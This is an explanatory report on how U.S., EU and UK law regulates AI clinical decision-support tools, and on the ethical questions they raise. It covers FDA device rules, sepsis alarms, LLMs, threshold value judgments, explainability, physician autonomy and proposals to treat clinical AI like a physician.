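# AI clinical decision-support tools: the ethical questions they raise and the case for regulating them like physicians

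## Clinical decision-support tools and how devices and doctors are regulated

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives patient-specific information or advice to someone making a care decision. Older forms are simple, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a reminder that a patient is due for a mammogram. Many newer ones use machine learning, and a few products now perform clinical tasks themselves. Clinical AI is a broader term for any AI system that performs or informs a clinical task, from a risk score to an agent that prescribes.

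In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces federal law on medical devices, while state law governs the practice of medicine, meaning the acts, such as diagnosing and prescribing, that a state reserves to licensed people. This division worked well enough when devices were things that doctors used, but it works less well now that some products do what a person would need a license to do.

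### Four kinds of tool

Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Its early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses, and each hour of delayed treatment can reduce survival by 8%, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota. This makes a sepsis risk score appealing. The score is a predictive model that estimates the probability of sepsis from vital signs and laboratory results in the electronic record, then alerts a nurse or doctor when that probability passes a set threshold. The best-known example comes from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, describes Epic's model as widely used.

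Image readers look for disease in scans and photographs. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in 2018, examines pictures of the retina and gives a screening decision for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. Image readers dominate the FDA's list of AI devices, which held 521 products in the fall of 2022. The total had reached about 1,600 by September 2026, with far more in radiology than in any other specialty, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). These totals don't show how many hospitals bought the products or how many scans the products read.

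A large language model (LLM) is a general-purpose AI model that reads and writes text. A doctor might ask one which blood thinner suits a patient with failing kidneys and get back a written answer with references. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, works this way. The FDA's list doesn't show how common such tools have become, because a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had not yet authorized any device built on generative AI (models that produce text or images). Doctors use these tools anyway, and Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes more and more clinicians working alongside AI assistants, though it gives no figure.

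The fourth kind is the AI agent, which carries out a series of steps toward a goal. An agent for prescription renewals, for example, might check the record, ask the patient about side effects and send the order to the pharmacy. These agents are still rare, and most discussion of them focuses on Utah's program for AI renewals.

### What the FDA reviews

The FDA's authority depends on whether a product is a medical device, a definition that has changed little since 1976. *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* (Thompson and Snyder, 2023) explains that the test is what the maker intends the product for. A product intended for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease is a device, whatever technology it uses. Software can therefore be a device on its own, which regulators call software as a medical device. Under the same test, a general chatbot that millions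 of people ask about their symptoms can remain outside the FDA's authority because its maker does not sell it for that purpose.

The FDA classes medical devices as low risk (Class I), moderate risk (Class II) or high risk (Class III), and the class affects which review a device needs. Most AI devices reach the market by the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, known as the predicate. A low- or moderate-risk product with no predicate goes through De Novo review instead, and can then serve as the predicate for others. Class III products generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The FDA can clear a product through 510(k) without finding that patients do better with it.

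Gerke, Babic and colleagues noted in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (2020) that every AI device the FDA had authorized up to then was "locked", meaning that the same input always gave the same result and the software did not learn from use. Changing the algorithm would probably have required another review, which gave companies a reason not to improve a mediocre product. The FDA has since made changes easier through predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes future changes in advance. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

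Gerke and colleagues' larger complaint was that the FDA reviews a product, while a patient's outcome also depends on who enters the data, how staff respond to alerts and what the insurer will pay for. If an insurer reimburses only the treatment that the software recommends, the doctor has little real power to overrule it. They cite computer-aided detection for mammograms as a warning. Medicare's administrators encouraged its use with payments in the early 2000s, but physicians using it performed no better than before, and in some ways worse.

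A regulator that took the point seriously might have to approve each tool hospital by hospital, which Gerke and colleagues concede is beyond any current agency. Smaller steps are possible, such as the FDA's requirement that the developer of IDx-DR set up a program to train staff to take usable pictures. Gerke and colleagues also think hospitals should see themselves as "hiring" an AI tool, since testing a new employee's knowledge does not show how well that person will work on a particular team.

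### The Cures Act exemption

In 2016 Congress took some CDS out of the device definition altogether, through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains how it reads the law. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
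2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, whether about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Under the first criterion, software that reads medical images is a device. Other cases depend on finer distinctions. A single blood glucose result from the laboratory is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Five consecutive heartbeat intervals from a portable heart recorder are also a pattern, even when the software takes them from the patient's existing record.

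Most of the argument is about the fourth criterion. The exemption assumes that a professional who can check the software's reasoning will do so. To help clinicians check it, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, which patients the data came from and which inputs were missing for the patient at hand. In one FDA example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is still a device because the doctor cannot see which information it used or which variables drove the result. This is so even though the developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and the decision is not urgent.

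In September 2022 the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. Because the statute uses the plural "recommendations", the agency expected exempt software to offer a list of options, even where only one made clinical sense. It also excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, is worse when there is little time to think.

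In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, Gottlieb (2025) argued that this went against what Congress had intended. Gottlieb ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, when it was more permissive. He worried that a tool able to combine scans, consultation reports and laboratory results would count as a device simply because it combined them well, and could subject the whole electronic record system to premarket review. He expected developers to respond by leaving out the useful features. He wanted the FDA to allow such tools onto the market if they met standards for design and validation, then use evidence from real use to check that they improved decisions. Two petitions, one of them from Thompson and Snyder's law firm, also asked the FDA to reconsider.

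The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a more modest change, and the text supports that reading. The main concession is for software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA will use "enforcement discretion", meaning that the software is still legally a device but the agency does not intend to apply the device rules to it. This protects developers less than an exemption would, since the FDA can reverse the policy without Congress. Time-critical software stays regulated. The FDA moved its objection from the third criterion to the fourth,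 on the ground that a clinician in a hurry cannot review the basis for a recommendation.

The FDA's paired examples show how small a change can move a tool across the line.

| Task | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular risk | Predicts future events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
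| Radiology report | Drafts a summary and diagnosis from the radiologist's findings | Also analyzes the image itself |
| Back pain | Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute pain after an injury |
| Lung transplant | Estimates the risk of death at 90 days and one year, for planning | Predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

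The FDA has not clearly defined two terms that determine how cases are decided. As Covington points out, it has not explained how a developer should judge that one recommendation is "clinically appropriate", or when a decision becomes "time-critical". The guidance also mentions machine learning only in passing, as one of several methods a developer might have to describe, and does not address chatbots for clinicians or AI-generated prescription renewals.

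An LLM that handles only text and is used by a clinician seems able to meet the first three of the four criteria. The fourth is harder because the FDA wants recommendations to come from "well-understood and accepted sources", and it wants the clinician to see how the software applied its logic to the patient. An LLM can print citations under an answer, but they do not show how the model got from the patient's details to that answer, and the FDA has not settled whether they are enough. An agent that renews a prescription with no professional involved falls outside the exemption, because the exemption covers software that informs a professional.

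### Sepsis tools on both sides of the line

Sepsis alarms should be easy to classify as devices. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyzes patient information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alarm, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision.

Some companies have put their tools through FDA review. The FDA (2024) granted De Novo authorization to Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore on April 2, 2024. This created a new category of Class II device, software "to aid in the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis", and established a predicate against which later products could be compared. The FDA (2026) cleared a second tool in the category, from Bayesian Health, through the 510(k) route on April 30, 2026. Bayesian Health describes its product as the first FDA-cleared AI device to detect sepsis before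 a clinician suspects it. Prenosis received its authorization two years earlier, so the claim to be first depends on detection before clinical suspicion.

Hospitals adopted Epic's score without FDA authorization, and it was already in wide use when a 2021 study cast doubt on its accuracy. Bobby Reddy Jr., the chief executive of Prenosis, complained to MedTech Dive that some companies were breaking the rules by marketing AI products without authorization. Reddy was talking about competitors, so his complaint deserves some skepticism, but the FDA's own example supports it.

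Timing is part of the explanation. The FDA did not spell out its view of sepsis alarms until 2022, six years after the Cures Act, and by then hospitals had built the older scores into their routines. FDA guidance also describes the agency's current thinking and is not legally binding, so a company that reads the statute differently can carry on until the FDA acts against it.

Hospitals that build their own models complicate regulation further. FDA rules excuse licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers when they make a device solely for their own practice. Thompson and Snyder think this exemption covers a doctor who writes an algorithm for the doctor's own patients, but they doubt it covers a hospital that hires data scientists to build one with some advice from physicians. As a result, nurses at two hospitals in the same city may see much the same sepsis warning even though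 the FDA has examined the software behind only one of them.

### The FDA's position on generative AI

The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to a handful of generative AI products, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiology report. This status speeds up contact with the agency but is not authorization. The FDA has also admitted generative tools to a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorization. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

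On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on the grounds that generative devices may bring risks that ordinary software and earlier AI devices do not. The agency explains on its page for the paper that the document is not draft guidance and changes no policy. The paper leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas in it.

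*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarizes a grid that classifies clinical software on two axes. The first is what the software does, in four steps: it informs without directing, directs an action, takes an action under a professional's supervision, or acts with full autonomy. The second is how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. A chatbot that summarizes a guideline would sit near the bottom of the first axis. An agent that renews prescriptions without supervision would sit at the top, and its place on the second axis would depend on the drug.

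The FDA is considering an approach to premarket review "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A product would first have to pass something like an examination, then perform well on real patient data or in a clinical setting. The reason is that an LLM can receive so many different inputs, and answer the same one in so many ways, that nobody can test them all. Digital Health Insights compares this to medical school, where students graduate without being tested on every possible patient.

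The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, points out that the FDA has offered this trade before in guidance on other devices, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Another proposal would let the developer of a model file information about it with the FDA in confidence. Other companies that build devices on that model could then, with permission, refer to the file in their own submissions. The FDA proposes no separate rules for agents, though it asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight.

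Covington notes that the FDA does not explain which generative tools are devices in the first place. The agency also does not show how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Many developers avoid the question by keeping their tools away from functions that could make them devices. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work.

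The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reported more than 500 submissions, which offered differing advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the grid, asked for refinements and reminded the agency that some software is not a device. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, had already welcomed the attention to monitoring after release, where Owens considers current standards too loose. Rules could take a while. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

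### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European device law has no equivalent of the Cures Act exemption. The EU's Medical Device Regulation normally requires software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions to be assessed by private organizations called notified bodies. The EU's AI Act treats AI in devices that need this assessment as high-risk and imposes duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical software under device law, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare.

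### How states and hospitals govern physicians

An American doctor answers to several authorities. A state medical board grants the license after medical school, national examinations and a period of supervised training. The license covers medicine in general, so each hospital decides which procedures the doctor may perform there, a process known as credentialing. The board can restrict, suspend or revoke the license for incompetent or unprofessional conduct. Patients who are harmed can sue for malpractice, and the court decides whether the doctor met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same situation.

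The FDA does not regulate medical practice, for reasons that Thompson and Snyder trace to the Constitution. Federal power over devices comes from Congress's authority to regulate interstate commerce. The Tenth Amendment leaves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government, and the states have long used theirs to regulate medical practice. Congress wrote this boundary into the device statute, providing that nothing in it may "limit or interfere with" a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with a patient. The FDA can therefore decide which uses a company may sell a sepsis score or an image reader for, but it cannot stop a doctor from using the product on a kind of patient its developer never tested it on.

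State boards probably do not supervise the software that the FDA leaves alone, although this arrangement assumes they do. Thompson and Snyder observe that the boards' structure and legal mandate do not equip them to review programs written by people who are not physicians. Some states also bar corporations from practicing medicine, which puts many of the companies and hospitals that build clinical AI outside the boards' supervision. The FDA has tended to fill such gaps. When hospitals began cleaning and reusing single-use devices to save money, the FDA treated them as manufacturers, and Congress backed it in 2002. It also claimed authority over pharmacies that mixed drugs in advance for more than one patient. In both cases, though, the FDA was extending its authority over makers of physical products, whereas renewing a prescription is a medical act.

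## Ethical principles that the tools challenge

Medical acts such as renewing a prescription come with ethical duties as well as legal ones. Doctors usually describe these duties using the four principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Respect for autonomy means letting patients make informed decisions about their own care. Beneficence means acting for the patient's good, and non-maleficence means avoiding harm. Justice means treating people fairly, including when there is not enough care for everyone.

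The principles often conflict, and the framework is designed not to rank them. A psychiatrist who holds a suicidal patient against the patient's will puts safety above autonomy, and another might reasonably do the opposite. A developer therefore can't make a tool ethical just by instructing it to follow all four.

In June 2021 the World Health Organization published a list of principles for AI in particular, in what WHO (2021) called the first global report on AI in health. ITU (2022), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, later issued its own edition of the guidance. It has six principles:

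1. Protect autonomy.
2. Promote human well-being, human safety and the public interest.
3. Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility.
4. Foster responsibility and accountability.
5. Ensure inclusiveness and equity.
6. Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable.

Autonomy, well-being and equity largely restate the older principles. The main additions are transparency and accountability. Doctors have always had to give reasons and answer for mistakes, but this hardly needed a separate principle while every decision came from a person the patient could question. The principle of responsive and sustainable AI is more practical. Under it, institutions should keep checking that a tool works, withdraw it if it doesn't, and avoid buying technology they cannot maintain.

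### How tools strain the principles

A tool can weaken a patient's autonomy because every recommendation is based on a goal, which the patient may not share. Most treatment algorithms are designed to maximize survival, according to *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, but some patients would rather have less pain. If the doctor relays the recommendation without asking what the patient wants, the choice between these goals has been made before the patient hears about it. WHO suggests tools that rank several options, so that doctors and patients can discuss them.

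A tool can do its narrow job well and still fail the principle of beneficence if the patient gains nothing. An accurate diagnosis helps only if someone can act on it, and WHO warns against AI screening in poor regions that would leave many people correctly diagnosed but untreated. Even a correct prediction can do harm, because someone whom a model identifies as likely to contract HIV may face stigma without ever becoming infected.

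AI tools challenge the principle of non-maleficence partly because a fault in a widely sold product can harm patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients. Every predictive model also produces both false alarms and missed cases, and changing the alert threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

Justice is at risk when the training data leave out some groups, as when a skin cancer model is trained mostly on one skin color. Better data would not settle every question of fairness, because some require people to decide which of the predicted effects matter more. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a standard equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was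 Black. The adjustment brought the estimate closer to measured kidney function, but from 2020 major hospitals objected that it could delay Black patients' eligibility for transplants and treated race as biology. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy against equity.

Complex models are not transparent because nobody can trace how billions of parameters produced a given answer. Accountability is also hard to assign because the developer, the hospital and the doctor each control only part of the decision.

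### The value judgment inside an alert

Even a simple alarm contains an ethical decision. Suppose a model gives each patient a probability *p* of having sepsis, and staff treat everyone above some threshold. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the classic way to find that threshold, which Pauker and Kassirer devised. It needs two quantities:

- *B*, the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease: how much better off that patient is treated than untreated.
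- *H*, the harm of treatment to a patient who does not have it: how much worse off that patient is treated than left alone.

If a patient has probability *p* of being sick, treatment brings an average gain of *p* × *B* and an average loss of (1 − *p*) × *H*, where *B* is the benefit to a sick patient and *H* is the harm to a healthy one. The gain and loss are equal when *p* = *H*/(*H* + *B*), so the alert should fire above that threshold. If *B* is nine times *H*, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Of 100 patients who each have a 10% risk, ten are sick and gain 9 units each, while ninety are healthy and lose 1 unit each, so treating all of them breaks even. If *B* is four times *H*, the threshold rises to 20%.

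Patients who agree on the medical facts can still disagree about the ratio. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a person minds the harms of treatment. Suppose a drug prevents 10 units of illness in a sick patient and causes 1 unit of side effects in anyone who takes it. The harm *H* is 1 and the net benefit *B* to a sick patient is 9, so the threshold is 10%. If another patient minds side effects twice as much, *H* is 2, *B* is 8, and the threshold is 20%. At a 15% risk of disease, the alarm should go off for the first patient but not the second.

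Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply the method to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. They assume that severe illness or death follows 95% of missed cancers, 15% of detected cancers and 5% of surgeries for benign tumors. *B* is then 95 − 15 = 80 and *H* is 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. In their data, 41% of the women had cancer. At that rate, their accuracy figures imply roughly the following results for 1,000 women.

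| Threshold | Cancers missed | Women without cancer flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 |
| 10% | 12 | 177 |
| 20% | 29 | 118 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 |

Raising the threshold from 10% to 20% spares about 59 women a false alarm but misses about 17 more cancers. A threshold of 31% produces the fewest total errors, so a developer who only wants to minimize errors will choose it. That choice treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unneeded operation, and few patients would agree. Wynants and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine the right threshold from the data alone, because it depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

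The formula works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the patients it scores at 10% have the disease. It also assumes that staff must decide whether to treat without further tests. But a sepsis alert usually sends someone to look at the patient before treatment, so the immediate harm of a false alarm is a few minutes of work and perhaps less attention to the next alarm. This would justify a lower threshold, but how much lower depends on how busy the ward is.

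A vendor that ships an alarm with a fixed threshold has in effect decided how many false alarms one detected case is worth. The patient is unlikely to know that anyone made this decision. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a better approach, a program in which the clinical team sees the number of alerts and the share of cases caught at several thresholds, then picks one. The team reasonably takes workload into account, but the patient still has no part in the choice. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends consulting patient focus groups as well as clinical experts, and warns that one threshold is unlikely to suit everyone.

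Wynants and colleagues often prefer to give patients the probability and let them set their own threshold. This makes sense for a tumor, when there is time to talk. They accept fixed risk groups in emergencies. Sepsis is an emergency, so it matters more who sets the threshold there.

### The values in a language model

An LLM's values come partly from the text it learned from and partly from people who write sample answers or rank the model's answers during training, so a hospital has no single threshold to inspect. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, an early model. Whoever writes the model's instructions can then steer it further. Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy, short but without a clear hormone deficiency, who might gain two centimeters from two years of daily growth hormone injections. The boy may think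 this worthwhile, while his doctor and his insurer may not. The researchers had GPT-4 assess the case as the doctor, as the insurer and as the parents, to show that a user can steer the same model toward any of these positions.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tried to measure the values that models apply when nobody steers them. They wrote 110 candidate dilemmas with the help of an LLM, and physicians rejected 60, leaving 50. Each case offers a choice between two medically reasonable options that favor different principles, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Twelve models answered every case ten times, and 25 physicians answered each case once.

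The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and the models were about as consistent on the cases that divided physicians as on the others. But a single physician asked the same question ten times might be just as consistent, so this result is less worrying than it may seem. Most of the models' priorities also fell within the range that Chandak and colleagues found among the physicians.

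The worry is that if many doctors use the same model, its one set of priorities could replace the range that patients now encounter across different doctors. The measurements are rough, though, because Chandak and colleagues inferred priorities from labels stating which principles each option promoted or violated, and physicians who labeled the cases again agreed with one another only 59% of the time.

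A model's default priorities would be less of a problem if its advice adapted to what patients said mattered to them. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested four models on a cancer case and a heart case, adding patient statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. Every answer acknowledged the patient's statement, but the advice moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale from conservative to aggressive. Basu reports this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible change, but it is 13% to 27% on the study's own index. The models also differed when no preference was stated, with GPT-5.2 averaging 3.5 on the scale and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaging 2.0.

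This was a pilot with two cases, and the models rated their own advice. Some of the statements, such as wanting a say in decisions, gave no reason to treat more or less aggressively, so it may be partly appropriate that the advice shifted so little. Newer models have replaced the ones Basu tested. Still, the result is a reason not to take a sentence like "given your preference for comfort" as proof that the preference changed the advice.

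One proposed remedy is for clinical AI tools to carry a label disclosing the values built into them, such as a preference for saving money or for aggressive treatment. A group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School wants this disclosure, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* Basu compares the idea to nutrition labels. GPT-5.2's advice was one point more aggressive in the heart case than in the cancer case, which suggests that one label per model would not be enough.

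### Whether an accurate tool needs an explanation

Some ethicists think a doctor should not act on advice that nobody can explain. Others hold that proven accuracy is enough. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without agreeing on how it works, because trials showed that it does. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, take a similar view of what matters most. They point out that since the rise of evidence-based medicine, doctors have judged a treatment mainly by whether it works, and a patient who recovers is not harmed by the lack of an explanation.

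Funer and Wiesing also report the opposing argument from Amann and colleagues that developers who can explain a model's output but choose not to are deliberately weakening the doctor's ability to catch mistakes in individual cases. For example, a doctor who sees that a sepsis score rose because of a fast heartbeat can discount it if the patient has just been climbing stairs, but cannot make this check if the tool gives only the score.

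The comparison with drugs is weaker than it seems. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy can change with the patients and the way staff record data. A doctor can also often see when a drug isn't working and stop it, but a missed diagnosis may go unnoticed until much later. Above all, the argument supports only tools proven to help patients, and neither accuracy on old records nor a 510(k) clearance is such proof.

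Explanations may not provide much protection either. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who found that doctors tended to accept AI advice uncritically when it agreed with their first impression. This led to errors in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions, and software that showed its reasoning did not meaningfully reduce the problem.

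WHO wants tools to be explainable "to the extent possible" and rigorously tested where they will be used, but it acknowledges that a more explainable model may be less accurate. If hospitals must choose between explainability and good trials, the trials seem to protect patients better. An explanation is most useful when there are no trials or the patient is unlike the people in them. Smith, Downer and Ives (2023), in *Clinicians and AI use*, ask whether patients should choose for themselves between a treatment the doctor can explain and an unexplained one that may work better.

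### The physician's own judgment

Some doctors fear that AI will take away their freedom to decide. Funer and Wiesing argue that this freedom differs from a patient's. Patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including a bad one, because it is their life. A doctor has professional autonomy only because general rules can't cover every case and somebody has to fit the treatment to the person. It follows that a doctor has no right to ignore a tool if patients demonstrably do better with it. The doctor may still depart from the tool's advice, and sometimes must, but has to argue that the advice is wrong for this patient.

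Funer and Wiesing think that right is meaningful only if a doctor has enough information to judge the tool, the skill to combine its advice with what the patient wants, and the practical freedom to reject that advice. The practical freedom may be the hardest to protect, because disagreeing with software takes more time and evidence than agreeing with it, and a doctor who fears a lawsuit may treat its recommendations as orders. If the tool recommends one treatment and the professional guideline another, a doctor who cannot see the tool's reasons may have little choice but to show the patient both and let the patient pick which source to trust, which is a poor form of shared decision-making.

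Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that where a tool is more accurate, doctors must consult it but need not defer to it. They believe that only a person can combine the evidence with a patient's values and circumstances. But doctors will sometimes overrule advice that was right. If they do this often enough, their freedom to overrule harms patients more than it helps them, and on Funer and Wiesing's account there would then be good reason to limit it. Whether this happens is a factual question, and the answer could well differ between reading a scan and planning end-of-life care.

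### Who answers for the decision

Smith and colleagues argue that an AI tool that takes an active part in decisions is neither a passive instrument nor a fellow professional. Professional rules assume that instruments work in fixed and predictable ways, and that colleagues can admit mistakes. Doctors must also act to stop an unsafe colleague from harming patients, and it is unclear what this duty requires when the unsafe advice comes from software. Smith and colleagues discuss systems that change as they are used, but their point about taking an active part also applies to locked software, which does not change with use. A locked LLM that proposes a diagnosis and a treatment plan does much of what a colleague would do, and the doctor only has to accept or reject the proposal.

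Omeljančiuk and colleagues call the result a "responsibility gap". They argue that the software cannot bear moral responsibility because it has no consciousness and does not understand right and wrong. The doctor can bear it, but may have had no way to foresee or check what the software did. They say this differs from the way medical teams have always shared responsibility, because a surgeon, a pharmacist and a nurse can each explain their part afterwards and question the others about theirs, whereas nobody may be able to reconstruct why a model gave its answer.

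They also criticize how the EU's AI Act divides the work. The developer must build a safe system, and the hospital must appoint a competent person to oversee it. That person is usually a clinician, who then answers for a product that others designed and bought.

WHO's guidance, in ITU's edition, proposes "collective responsibility" to prevent cases where "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". Everyone who develops or deploys the tool would share responsibility for harm, regardless of their intent or how much control they had. This gives each of them a reason to be careful, and an injured patient does not first have to work out who was at fault. But it is less fair to a doctor who did everything right. Dividing responsibility in proportion to control seems easier to defend, and would put more of it on developers and hospitals than on the clinician using the tool. Who must pay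 compensation is a separate legal question.

### Two proposals from 2026

Omeljančiuk and colleagues want to replace bare oversight with "meaningful human control", and they set five requirements for it:

1. Clinical judgment comes first, so a clinician can always override the software.
2. No workflow may force clinicians to follow it.
3. Clinicians can trace how a decision came about and understand the tool's limits.
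4. Patients know when AI contributes to their care, and what it is for.
5. Clinicians decide which of the available tools to use for a patient.

Article 14 of the AI Act already covers some of this by requiring developers of high-risk systems to let the human overseer understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues reply that an override button is of little use in a hospital that punishes people for pressing it. They describe image-reading software that moves on automatically when the radiologist agrees with it but requires a justification when the radiologist disagrees. A developer could satisfy Article 14 and still sell such a product. The ban on forced automation is therefore the most useful of the five, and a hospital could check its tools for forced automation.

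The requirement about choosing tools is harder to accept. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that a patient's right to consent to treatment should not let the patient limit which tools the clinician uses. WHO wants informed consent to cover the use of machine learning in diagnosis and treatment, and wants people who refuse it to still receive essential care. The proposal also does not clearly cover an agent that renews prescriptions without a clinician, because all five requirements depend on someone being present to exercise judgment.

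*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) assumes that agents will soon make some decisions with little or no human supervision. It describes a hypothetical agent in charge of a 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer. Two lines of treatment have failed, and the patient wants to keep fighting whatever the odds. If the agent recommends palliative care, it overrides the patient's clear wish. If it gives a third treatment, the side effects may kill the patient. A human doctor would face the same dilemma, but could ask what the patient is hoping for and perhaps find that they disagree less than it seemed.

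Bisson and colleagues propose building ethical safeguards into the agent and the institutions around it. A separate "ethical reasoning module" would review the agent's decisions and record the trade-offs for auditors. Risky or irreversible steps would trigger human review, and a profile of the patient's values, updated as the patient's views changed, would guide the agent. Hospital ethics committees would get tools and training to examine agents' decisions. Developers would test agents on a public collection of ethical cases, and regulators would try them in sandboxes, where real clinics use them under supervision for a limited time.

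Nobody has tested the package as a whole, and existing evidence raises doubts about parts of it. Basu tried something like the reasoning module by having a second AI step audit the ethics of GPT-5.2's advice, but this changed none of the study's measures. That was a single case, so it doesn't rule out a better design. The test cases have a deeper problem, because Chandak and colleagues deliberately chose dilemmas on which reasonable physicians differ, so an examiner cannot mark either answer wrong. Such a test could still catch an agent that ignores what the patient said or hides a serious risk. Mandatory human review of irreversible steps looks the most promising part because nobody has to settle the ethics in advance, though the reviewer needs the time and knowledge to step in.

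## The argument for regulating clinical AI like a physician

Some lawyers were comparing clinical software to doctors a decade before the current licensing proposals, to work out who should pay when the software harmed a patient. Their usual example was Watson, a computer system that IBM adapted to answer doctors' questions after it won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

Allain (2013), in *From Jeopardy! to Jaundice*, asked how a court would classify Watson. Its closest human counterpart was a consulting physician, who advises the doctor in charge of a case. But a consultant who gives informal advice without seeing the patient usually owes the patient no legal duty. In a 1990 Michigan case, a doctor telephoned two colleagues for advice, and the court ruled that neither owed the patient a duty. If Watson was such a consultant, patients could not sue for malpractice over its advice. A product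 liability claim would also be difficult, because courts seldom treated software as a product and a device manufacturer normally has to warn only the doctor.

Allain proposed that while Watson only advised doctors, courts should treat the software, its owner and the doctors as one enterprise and split any award equally among them. An equal split is simple, but a doctor who barely took part would owe as much as one who made the mistake. Under the proposal, once such systems treated patients directly, the law would make each one a "quasi-juridical person" that patients could sue by name. The owner would act for it in court, as directors do for a corporation, and would have to insure it against malpractice. A medical panel would judge its decisions by the standard of a reasonable human physician.

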